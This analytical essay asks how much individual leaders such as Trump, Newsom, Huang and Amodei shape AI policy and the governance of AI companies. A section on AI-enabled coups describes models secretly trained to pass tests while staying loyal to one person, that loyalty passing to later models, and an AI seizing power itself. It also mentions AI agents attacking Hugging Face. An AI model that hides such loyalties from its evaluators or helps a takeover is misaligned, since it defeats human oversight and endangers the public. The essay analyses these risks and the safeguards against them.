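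AI policy can reverse even when the same person stays in office. President Trump's administration stopped sales of one AI chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 and signed another a year later. A policy difference between two office-holders is therefore good evidence of personal influence only if it is larger than reversals like these.

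### From Biden to Trump

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 made companies report any model they trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and share the results of their safety tests. No known model had reached that threshold at the time. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, but much of Biden's other AI policy lasted longer.

| Biden's policy | What Trump's administration did | Outcome |
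|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reports on the largest models | Revoked the order | Ended |
| AI Safety Institute, which tests models if companies agree | Renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and pointed it towards national security | Survived |
| Rules for federal agencies' own use of AI | Replaced them in April 2025 but kept chief AI officers and extra checks on high-impact uses | Survived in another form |
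| Federal land for data centres | Cancelled Biden's order in July 2025 and offered federal land under a new one | Returned |
| Ban on selling the best AI chips to China | Kept it for the newest chips and loosened it for older ones | Survived in part |
| Worldwide licences for AI chips | Dropped the rule in May 2025 and issued a narrower one in November 2026 | Returned in part |

Ending compulsory reports was mostly a party decision. Republicans had promised in their 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order, so almost any Republican president would have done so. Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate, would very probably have kept the order, since as vice-president she had announced the AI Safety Institute.

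The institute's new name is weaker evidence about Trump than it seems, because Britain's Labour government had dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute four months earlier. The American centre kept testing models, with one exception, which pleased Nvidia. In the summer of 2026, the administration told developers that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary tests, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*, which cites Reuters.

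Trump's opposition to state AI laws is a better example of him going further than his party. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, though some Republicans joined the majority only after a compromise collapsed. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Who designed the chip controls?

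In October 2022, Biden's administration required licences to sell advanced AI chips to China and made those licences almost impossible to get. The rule covered chips that were both very fast and able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips. Nvidia made a version that exchanged only 400 gigabytes a second and sold it in China. A year later, officials dropped the data-transfer test and looked only at processing power, so Nvidia designed a weaker chip called the H20.

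Several officials behind the controls had worked on the idea before they joined the government. Jason Matheny, Ben Buchanan and Saif Khan came to the White House from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Matheny had founded in 2019. Khan had argued there for controls on chipmaking equipment. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in September 2022 that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies.

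Different officials would probably also have imposed some controls on chip exports to China in 2022. Trump's first administration had already cut the Chinese company Huawei off from advanced chips and pressed the Netherlands not to sell China the most advanced chipmaking machines. In 2021 a bipartisan commission recommended keeping China's chip industry two generations behind. The officials in office in 2022 more plausibly affected the form of the controls, by restricting the whole country's access to AI chips instead of listing individual companies. That design stayed in place after the presidency changed hands, and the arguments since have mostly been about where to set the limit.

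### The H20: banned, then released

The first dispute over that limit under Trump shows how unreliable personal access can be. In early April 2025, Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida home, and news outlets soon reported that the White House had dropped its plan to restrict the H20. Days later, Nvidia announced that it would need a licence after all. The company had no grace period to sell its inventory and wrote off $4.5 billion, according to the Observer.

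The administration reversed its decision three months later, as Becher describes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Huang had met Trump at the White House shortly before. But American officials were also negotiating with China, which had restricted exports of the rare earths that US manufacturers need. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the H20 was part of that deal. Trump later said he had asked Huang for 20% of the revenue from Chinese sales and that Huang had bargained him down to 15%.

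Hardly any of these chips reached China. Beijing discouraged companies from buying the H20, partly on security grounds, and Nvidia sold about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October 2025. That is about 1% of what the ban had cost Nvidia in April.

### Did Huang change the H200 decision?

In December 2025, Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a considerably more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers. In January, the Commerce Department issued a rule under which officials would judge each application separately instead of presuming that they would refuse it. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions. Outside laboratories had to test the chips in the United States, and a company's shipments to China could not exceed half of what it supplied to American customers. The government would collect a 25% tariff when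 the chips passed through the United States.

There is a lot of evidence that Huang was involved. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that the decision followed months of his lobbying. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, is quoted in The New Republic's *Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Confirms Trump Put Our National Security for Sale* as saying that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told members of Congress in December 2026 that Trump had personally negotiated the government's cut with Huang. According to Meeks, Teter had warned that Nvidia had no lawful way to hand over a share of its profits, and the administration then chose a tariff instead. The magazine also reports that Huang told lawmakers Nvidia had given $25 million to Trump's White House ballroom before the approval.

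Nvidia used this access again when officials wrote the detailed conditions. On a call in January 2026, Teter told more than a dozen of them that he had met with Trump and Huang, and said, "He wants this to go fast", according to Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), which relays an investigation by Semafor. The draft would have made sellers vet anyone who bought more than a few thousand chips, and Nvidia wanted to raise that threshold to tens of thousands.

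Nvidia also showed the proposed conditions to Alibaba and ByteDance, which suggested changes, and Teter explained their position to the government, according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). Nobody has established whether officials accepted any of these changes. The Commerce Department replied that agencies have long discussed licence conditions with applicants. But The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

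So Huang helped set the terms and probably sped up the licences, but Trump might have approved the sales without him. Lutnick also favoured them, and Trump announced the decision after a summit with Xi Jinping, China's leader. The new rule also covered a chip from AMD, whose chief executive had no comparable friendship with the president. Trump's administration never agreed to Huang's larger request, which was to sell Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

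Comparing the two presidents is more informative, because Jensen Huang was Nvidia's chief executive under both. In May 2023, Huang warned publicly that the export controls could do enormous damage to American technology companies. Biden's officials tightened them five months later. Huang later made much the same arguments to Trump, so the change of president probably mattered more than Huang's persuasiveness. Almost any head of Nvidia would have asked for access to the Chinese market, but few would have had the chance to negotiate with the president in person.

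The difference also seems to come from Trump more than from his party. Some of the strongest critics of the H200 sales were Republican committee chairs in Congress. One, Brian Mast, used his legal powers to publish the licence figures in November 2026. A Republican president who shared Mast's views would have found plenty of support for keeping the ban. Trump's cabinet was divided too. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed for some time to blacklist Megaspeed, Alice Huang's former company, while Lutnick's department let exports continue, according to Head Topics' *Trump administration blacklists Megaspeed and tightens Nvidia chip export rules to China*.

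### How few chips arrived

The H200 decision looks large in the figures Mast released, though approval was only one step toward shipping the chips. Companies had asked to ship 3.4 million chips to China, and the administration had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that the approvals included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both companies are on the Pentagon's list of firms it says are linked to the Chinese military.

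| Stage | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Companies applied to ship, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million |
| US government approved in the same months | 879,000 |
| In storage in Hong Kong in November 2026, waiting for Beijing's permission | About 600,000 |
| Several large Chinese internet companies received | About 10,000 each |

The first two rows include AMD's chips, and the last two come from Reuters reports that Republic World relays. No chips had arrived by May. In July, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Sales then picked up, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter ending 25 October. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, or 9% of the number approved. At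 the same price, the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be worth $18 billion, so Nvidia can't have counted most of them as sales that quarter.

Beijing was the main obstacle, because it wanted Chinese companies to use Chinese chips. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that China had largely refused the H200, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). A legal sale needs permission from both governments, so the number delivered can't exceed either one's limit:

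**most chips that can be delivered = the smaller of Washington's limit and Beijing's limit**

China can import only as many American chips as both Washington and Beijing allow. Under an American ban, that number is zero, whatever Beijing's limit. Suppose Washington then raises its limit to 879,000 while Beijing allows 80,000. The American decision adds 80,000 chips, and raising the limit further would add none. Trump's choice was unusual for an American president, but Xi's government cancelled most of its effect, at least for the first year. If Beijing allowed more chips, the same American policy could matter much more.

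This also makes it hard to judge how much difference Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, has made. Five days after Huang resigned, she said that Nvidia was no longer shipping these chips to China, and gave no reason. Huang had been the loudest advocate of such sales, but he might have stopped shipments too, with hundreds of thousands of chips stuck in Hong Kong.

### Closing the loophole

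China had other ways to get computing power. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that Chinese companies got 24% of their AI computing power by renting Nvidia chips abroad and another 22% from smuggled chips. Renting was legal because Trump's administration had dropped Biden's worldwide rule in May 2025, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*.

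On 16 November 2026, four days after Huang resigned, the administration announced a rule to close this loophole (NPR, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, 2026). Foreign data centres now need a licence to rent out significant amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Those already doing so have until February to get a licence or drop the customers. Exports of advanced chips to five countries, including Malaysia, also need licences. So the administration restored part of what Trump had discarded 18 months earlier, with the same president and commerce secretary in office.

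The timing suggests that Huang's influence had delayed the rule. Infostart's *Jensen Huang bőrdzsekije újra fénylik, de az Nvidia mozgástere egyre szűkül* (2026), which relays a *Financial Times* report, says that the government acted once he had left, and that the investigations have made it hard for him to argue his old position. However, officials could hardly have written such a complicated rule in four days, so they must have begun while he was still in charge. The scandal may have persuaded Trump to approve it.

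Huang's return on 23 November partially tests whether his access to Trump was the main obstacle to the rule. If it was, the rule might have weakened once he was back. Instead, Nvidia told customers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia within days that it would not deliver advanced chips. A week after his return, it said it would require many overseas customers to use a tracking tool, according to Hindustan Times' *He Was Jensen Huang’s ‘Pit Bull’ in D.C. Now He’s Playing Defense*. The historian Chris Miller argues in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem* that Huang's return is unlikely to help Chinese companies overcome the restrictions.

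Two weeks is too short to be sure. The rule exempts chips used for social media and other commercial purposes, and officials will decide each application separately, so a friendly administration could still grant many licences. Huang also had less to offer the president when every meeting between them would attract attention. A lobbyist's access is probably most useful while few people are following the issue, and Teter's testimony has made that lack of attention harder to regain. When lawmakers asked whether Huang had wanted Teter to raise Megaspeed with the government as a favour to Alice Huang, Teter replied that one "must consider the possibility", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026).

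### California: one governor, two answers

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, after both houses of California's legislature had passed it by large majorities. Legislators could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote, but they hadn't overridden one for more than 40 years. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which had the same author, Senator Scott Wiener. The two bills have similar aims but give the state quite different powers.

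| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train | Over 10²⁶ calculations, with most duties only for companies that earn over $500 million a year |
| Safety plan | Company must publish and follow one | Company must publish and follow one |
| Release | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No equivalent ban |
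| Shutdown | Company must be able to shut the model down | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | No requirement |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

The veto delayed the requirement for published safety plans by about a year, since SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The delay made little difference to companies that already planned to publish one. The other provisions changed far more. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation that caused serious harm, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53. California has not enacted SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases, its shutdown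 requirement or its compulsory audits.

In 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, a bill by Senator Jerry McNerney that brought back outside checks in a milder form than SB 1047. As McNerney introduced it in 2025, companies could choose to have state-approved private organisations certify their safety measures, and certification would help them defend themselves in court. SB 1047 would have penalised companies that refused outside checks.

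Newsom's decisions to veto SB 1047 and sign SB 53 seem to have depended more on the burden on companies than on his stated reason for the veto. He objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, but he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed SB 1047, whereas by 2025 several leading companies already published the kind of safety plan that SB 53 requires. Newsom had also asked a group of experts that included Fei-Fei Li for advice, and Wiener based much of SB 53 on their report.

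In Greenstein's terms, the veto was indispensable, because the bill would have become law without it. Newsom himself may have been more replaceable, since Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill and another Democratic governor might well have vetoed it. A governor who signed it would have given companies legal duties that are harder to remove than an executive order, though the federal government could still have challenged those duties. A Justice Department task force announced in November 2026 will coordinate the department's civil lawsuits over AI, and has taken over the work of an AI task force set up that January, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

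### Britain: a new party keeps the institute

Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, held the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States and China both signed its declaration. Sunak also announced a permanent AI Safety Institute, which grew out of a task force he had given £100 million that spring. Labour won the July 2024 election, and Keir Starmer replaced Sunak.

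Starmer's government kept the AI Safety Institute, its testing work and most of its leadership. In February 2025, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, not on bias or freedom of speech. That month, Britain and the United States both refused to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. A Labour government and a Republican administration were moving in the same direction, which suggests that circumstances at the time influenced policy more than party did.

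Labour did cancel one large project, a supercomputer in Edinburgh, and later bring it back. In August 2024 it shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects, including the supercomputer, saying the Conservatives had not set aside the money. In June 2025 it promised up to £750 million for a supercomputer in the city.

The parties' promises on legislation differed more than their actions. Sunak had said he would not rush to regulate. Labour promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 it hadn't introduced a bill. Like the US, Britain depended on companies to let its institute test their models.

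Sunak probably affected when Britain got the institute, in 2023, more than whether it would eventually have one. After ChatGPT's release, any prime minister would have faced questions about AI, but not every one would have hosted an international summit within a year. There is little evidence of what Penny Mordaunt, his last rival for the leadership in 2022, would have done. Once the institute had expert staff and access to companies' models, a new government had good reasons to keep it, whoever had started it.

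### Trump signs an accord

Trump was still rejecting regulation in mid-September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and Amodei had called for a slower pace. According to Axios, he said that a strong, smart president was the only guardrail AI needed. On 29 September, leaders of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that includes internal and external reviews of their work. Five days later, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026).

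Events gave any president strong reasons to act on AI. The Korea Times' *Trump confirms national intelligence chief as new AI czar* (2026) reports that voters were pressing lawmakers to slow AI down, and that a run of accidents at OpenAI had strengthened their concerns. AI companies' leaders were also asking for action. In July 2023, under much less pressure, Biden had also invited AI companies to the White House, where seven of them promised internal and external testing of their models. Trump and Biden are very different presidents, but both chose voluntary arrangements because they were quick and did not need Congress.

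The two presidents' next steps are more revealing. Within about three months, Biden signed an order that made some reporting compulsory. Trump called his accord "morally binding" and created a task force. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that the force has 120 days to write about AI's risks and opportunities. It will also review how the government learns of hacks and other incidents, and suggest ways to improve the response under existing powers. The Justice Department's new task force will coordinate prosecutions and advise on laws that promote AI "without burdensome regulation".

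Trump refused to go further, but his likely successor, Vice-President JD Vance, might have done the same. Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". A Harris administration would probably have kept the reporting rules and might have strengthened them after the accidents. The minimal response therefore seems to have resulted more from the administration's general approach than from Trump alone, though other Republicans, including some in Congress, wanted more.

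On 29 September Trump also ordered the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and in November he claimed that the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the term mandatory, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*. Probably no other president would have done this, but it is hard to see how it affects what any company builds.

The choice of Clayton could matter more. He is a lawyer who has led the Securities and Exchange Commission and federal prosecutors in Manhattan, and he has no background in the technology industry. Zvi Mowshowitz called him an excellent pick and "a great relief", given the other plausible candidates. But Clayton opposes a pause and told *The Wall Street Journal* that "The risk of not being first is high." David Sacks, the investor who held the role before him, now supports the companies' talk of slowing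 down. He said in September that their leaders should stop pretending to need anyone's permission.

Neither man could have imposed rules on the companies himself. Clayton can influence what Trump hears. Trump wrote in a post, quoted in Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, that the force's first aim is for America to keep leading the world. If the 120 days began with Clayton's appointment, the report is due at the start of February 2027. A recommendation to make companies report incidents would be better evidence of Clayton's influence than anything he has done so far, because Trump has said he prefers voluntary promises.

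The weeks after the accidents may have been a critical juncture, when a president could have secured rules that would outlast his presidency. Trump instead chose an accord that companies can leave and a task force that the next president can dissolve.

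## Could AI make individual leaders matter more?

Leaders need other people to carry out most of their decisions, and soldiers, officials and engineers can delay an order, leak it or refuse it. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and planned to storm the Russian parliament. Officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to take part, and the coup collapsed after three days. If AI could do the work of such officers, leaders would need the consent of fewer people, and it would matter more who the leaders were.

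### Why leaders need other people

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors explained this dependence in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). In their selectorate theory, the *selectorate* is everyone with a say in who leads, and the *winning coalition* is the part of it whose support a leader needs to stay in power. A democratic leader needs millions of supporters, too many to bribe, so it is cheaper to keep them by providing good public services. An autocrat may need only a few hundred generals and officials, and can pay them directly.

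Those supporters stay loyal partly because a new leader might not need them. If the new leader fills the coalition at random from the selectorate, each of them has this chance of keeping a place:

**chance of a place under a new leader = size of winning coalition ÷ size of selectorate**

If a leader relies on a coalition of 1,000 supporters from a selectorate (the people with a say in choosing the leader) of 10,000, each supporter has a 10% chance of a place in the next leader's coalition. If AI let the leader manage with 50 supporters, that chance would fall to 0.5%. Each supporter would have more to lose from a change of leader, and the leader would have fewer people to pay. But AI might also shrink the selectorate, because soldiers and officials have little say once they have no work to withhold. With a coalition of 50 and a selectorate of 100, the chance would be 50%, and supporters would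 have much less reason to stay loyal. So AI may protect a leader from the public more reliably than from the inner circle.

People can also refuse an order without trying to change the leader. Suppose an order needs *n* people, and any one of them can stop it:

**chance that nobody refuses = (1 − chance that one person refuses)ⁿ**

If each person independently has a 2% chance of refusing, an order that needs 100 people to comply succeeds 13% of the time, and one that needs five succeeds 90% of the time. Real refusals are not independent, since soldiers watch one another and one refusal can lead to many more.

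Staff are also a check on the leaders of AI companies, though they can push in either direction. They have more power in large numbers, because a company can lose a few people far more easily than hundreds. In 2023, about 700 OpenAI employees helped bring a chief executive back by threatening to leave. In October 2026, the company fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", while the researchers said it was putting its corporate interests before safety, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

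An AI company could withstand losing more of its employees if AI did their work. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the company's share prospectus to mean that its core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A company that succeeded at this would have much less to fear from a walkout.

### How a small group could seize power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could almost entirely remove the need for human cooperation. They consider AI that outperforms the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. In their summary, they name the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to stage a coup, and they think one could happen even in an established democracy.

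One argument that AI could make individual leaders matter more is that AI systems might obey whoever controls them, while officials and soldiers can refuse orders out of conscience or to protect their careers. A head of state who replaced enough of these people with AI systems would no longer have to persuade anyone to carry out orders.

An AI system's loyalty to one person could also be secret. Someone inside an AI company might train a model to behave normally in tests while serving that person's interests. If the model helped to train later models, it could pass the loyalty on to them. An army that bought those systems might not discover the loyalty until a coup was under way.

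Senior people could also keep the most capable systems to themselves. With exclusive access to superhuman planning, persuasion and hacking, they could gradually gain enough power to take over. Wiblin (2025), in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, lists several ways a takeover could happen. Plotters could take control of an existing army, a private group could build its own automated force, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle checks and balances.

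A successful coup would also make the winner's choices last, because the winner could suppress competitors who might have undone them and pick successors who would preserve them. Even a small chance of a coup therefore adds a lot to the expected influence of anyone in a position to attempt one. But nobody has staged a coup of this kind, so any estimate of that chance is a judgement about future systems.

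Davidson and his colleagues want AI projects to enforce rules against misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several outside parties. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, supervise frontier projects more closely and buy critical systems from several independent providers.

Some of these safeguards reduce one threat but increase another. If a single company equipped a whole army, the company's leader could secretly make every system loyal to themselves, and using several suppliers would make that harder. But the Pentagon's agreements with eight companies made it easier for the government to do without any company that refuses to cooperate. Buying from many suppliers therefore protects a country better against the head of an AI company than against its own head of state.

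Models built to refuse illegal orders could restore part of the check that soldiers provide. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over Claude's restrictions suggests that governments may not want this. Copies of one model would also tend to make the same decision, so the people who trained it would in effect decide for the whole army.

### Leaders with malevolent traits

When fewer people can refuse a leader's orders, the leader's character matters more. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) points out that highly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic dictators were involved in some of history's greatest catastrophes. Althaus and Baumann fear such people could do even more damage with advanced technology. Few people have these traits to an extreme degree, but Althaus and Baumann think those who do are more likely than others to seek and gain power.

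The earlier calculation shows why rare personalities matter more when leaders have wide discretion. Suppose two leaders in a hundred would order a massacre. If carrying it out takes 100 people, the chance that a random leader gives the order and it succeeds is about 0.3%. If it takes five people, the chance is 1.8%, nearly seven times as high, even though leaders are no more likely to give the order. This agrees with the finding that leaders affect economic growth more where fewer people can stop them.

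It is less certain how much of the harm came from the dictators' personalities. Historians and psychologists have mostly judged those personalities from a distance, after the dictators' crimes were known. Nobody has counted the people with similar traits who may have run ordinary governments without killing anyone.

Althaus and Baumann suggest screening candidates for powerful posts, but they acknowledge that someone would first have to develop tests that people cannot manipulate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidates are malevolent, and a test catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the others. Of the 830 who pass, 2.4% are malevolent. If malevolent candidates learn to fake their answers and the test catches only 20% of them, that share rises to 9%, close to the 10% without a test, and the test still excludes 90 harmless people.

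Whoever ran the test would also gain power, since a leader could use it to disqualify rivals. *Risks from malevolent actors*, a career-advice profile from 80,000 Hours, says that working on these risks could be among the best ways to improve the long-term future, but that the organization knows of fewer good opportunities there than in its top priority areas.

### What would still limit a leader

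Exclusive access to the best AI lasts only as long as a company's lead. In November 2026, the leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were within four points of one another on the Artificial Analysis index. If one company's leader tried to seize power, other companies and states would have AI of similar strength to resist with. But the index covers models that companies have made available, and a company might keep a much stronger one to itself. If that model sped up the company's research, the company's lead could grow.

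A plotter would have to trust the AI as well. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that someone who used AI to take over could not easily use people to keep the AI under control, so it might seize power for itself. This risk would probably deter a careful plotter more than a reckless one.

AI could also make leaders more alike, if they ask similar models for advice. Suppose one chief executive would delay a release by two months and another would delay it by eight. Both get advice from a model to wait four months, and each moves halfway towards that advice. They now choose three months and six, which halves the gap between them. Which of them is in charge then matters less, but the people who trained the model have influenced both.

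Automated work can leave better records than human work does. METR counted how many agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face, which would be much harder with people who had planned in conversation. But records restrain a leader only if someone outside the leader's control can read them and act on them. At an AI company, that depends largely on who has the power to remove whom from their position.

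### Who controls Anthropic?

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh the public interest against profit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this form doesn't make directors accountable to the public, so the company created a trust to choose some of them. Under the original design, the number of directors the trust could elect would rise over time, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

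By the time Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, the trust had the right to elect four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes. Its four directors could dismiss him if they agreed, and the trust can replace the directors it has elected.

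In early October, the trust had not filled all four of its seats on Anthropic's board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes how a director's resignation in May left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. For months, then, the trust did not have the board majority it was entitled to. Amodei could break ties, except where he had a conflict of interest.

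Anthropic's seven founders first received extra voting power when the company listed. They jointly hold one share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters, including the election of the directors the trust doesn't choose. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that this share would let each founder keep a say in that vote even after giving away 98% of their own shares, and that each has pledged to give away 80%. The joint share lapses once the group has had fewer than three members for 90 days. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, so four of the others could outvote Amodei.

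After the founders' share lapses, the board will split into three groups with three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. That would slow anyone trying to take over the company, but also anyone trying to replace a bad board.

Although the trust has four seats, Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule it. In a dispute like OpenAI's in 2023, when staff had no vote and had to threaten to leave, Anthropic's employees would have a formal way to help the founders win. The trust therefore seems better protected against outside investors than against founders and staff who agree.

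Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. In October its four members were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and a Harvard physicist. The trust has appointed directors, but there is no public sign that it has ever removed one.

### OpenAI, Meta and xAI

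When OpenAI's restructuring took effect in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, had the power to remove the company's directors. But seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board.

The eighth, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, chaired a safety committee that could require OpenAI to hold back a model. OpenAI presented its 2026 pauses as the company's own decisions, so they are not clear examples of the committee using this power.

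| Company | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Who chooses those people | Has anyone used the power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The board | The trust chooses four directors, and shareholders, led by the founders, choose three | No |
| OpenAI | The board | The OpenAI Foundation | Yes, an earlier board did in 2023, for five days |
| Meta | The board | Shareholders, and Zuckerberg has most of the votes | No |
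| SpaceX, which owns xAI | The board | Shareholders, among whom Musk has the most power | No |

Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares that carry ten votes each, so other investors can propose changes but can't pass them without him. According to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, Meta resisted shareholders who raised children's safety for years, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns. SpaceX's recent listing concentrated power with Musk, according to the same report, while Anthropic's arrangement spreads it among seven people.

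Those seven have worked together since before they left OpenAI, so they may be less of a check on Amodei than seven strangers would be. Still, a group like this can remove a leader who changes for the worse, whereas Meta's investors could not remove Zuckerberg without his consent.

Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to let in outside evaluators. These evaluators cannot dismiss anyone, but they could help others use their powers better by giving directors information that doesn't come from the chief executive. For this to work, they would have to be free to report to the trust, the Foundation or a regulator without the chief executive's permission.

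### Trusting a person or an institution

Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, argued in 2026 that a safety plan fails if it rests on trust in one person. Even someone trustworthy can leave, make a mistake or change under pressure, and outsiders can't easily tell when this has happened. Murati, who briefly replaced Altman, made a similar point when she told The New Yorker, "We need institutions worthy of the power they wield." IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* quotes her and reports a former OpenAI researcher's claim that Altman set up structures that constrained him only "on paper" and then manoeuvred around them.

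Toner's warning applies to the promise Amodei made on the day Anthropic listed. He said the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He may well mean it, but it would not be his successor's promise, and public shareholders have no power to enforce it.

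The usual reply is that institutions also depend on the people in them. IBTimes UK gives an example from OpenAI in late 2022, based on journalist Ronan Farrow's account. Altman allegedly told the board that a safety panel had approved some features of a forthcoming model. Toner, a director, asked for the documents and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial ones. If the account is accurate, the board's right to see those documents mattered only because she chose to use it.

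Mackenzie, Punj and colleagues (2025), in *Levers of Power in the Field of AI*, questioned 12 decision-makers in business, government, universities and civil society. Most felt able to change their organisations, especially during a crisis. A senior rabbi described reimagining centuries of tradition within days when the pandemic began. But the sample was very small and the answers were self-reported. One senator also said he had little influence over the people he worked with.

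Some rules depend on character much less than others. If each of the trust's four directors had an independent 70% chance of voting for a justified dismissal, all four would do so only 24% of the time. California's requirement to report serious incidents within 15 days, by contrast, doesn't need anyone to act against a colleague. A company can still break that law, but the deadline is fixed and the people who enforce it don't work for the chief executive.
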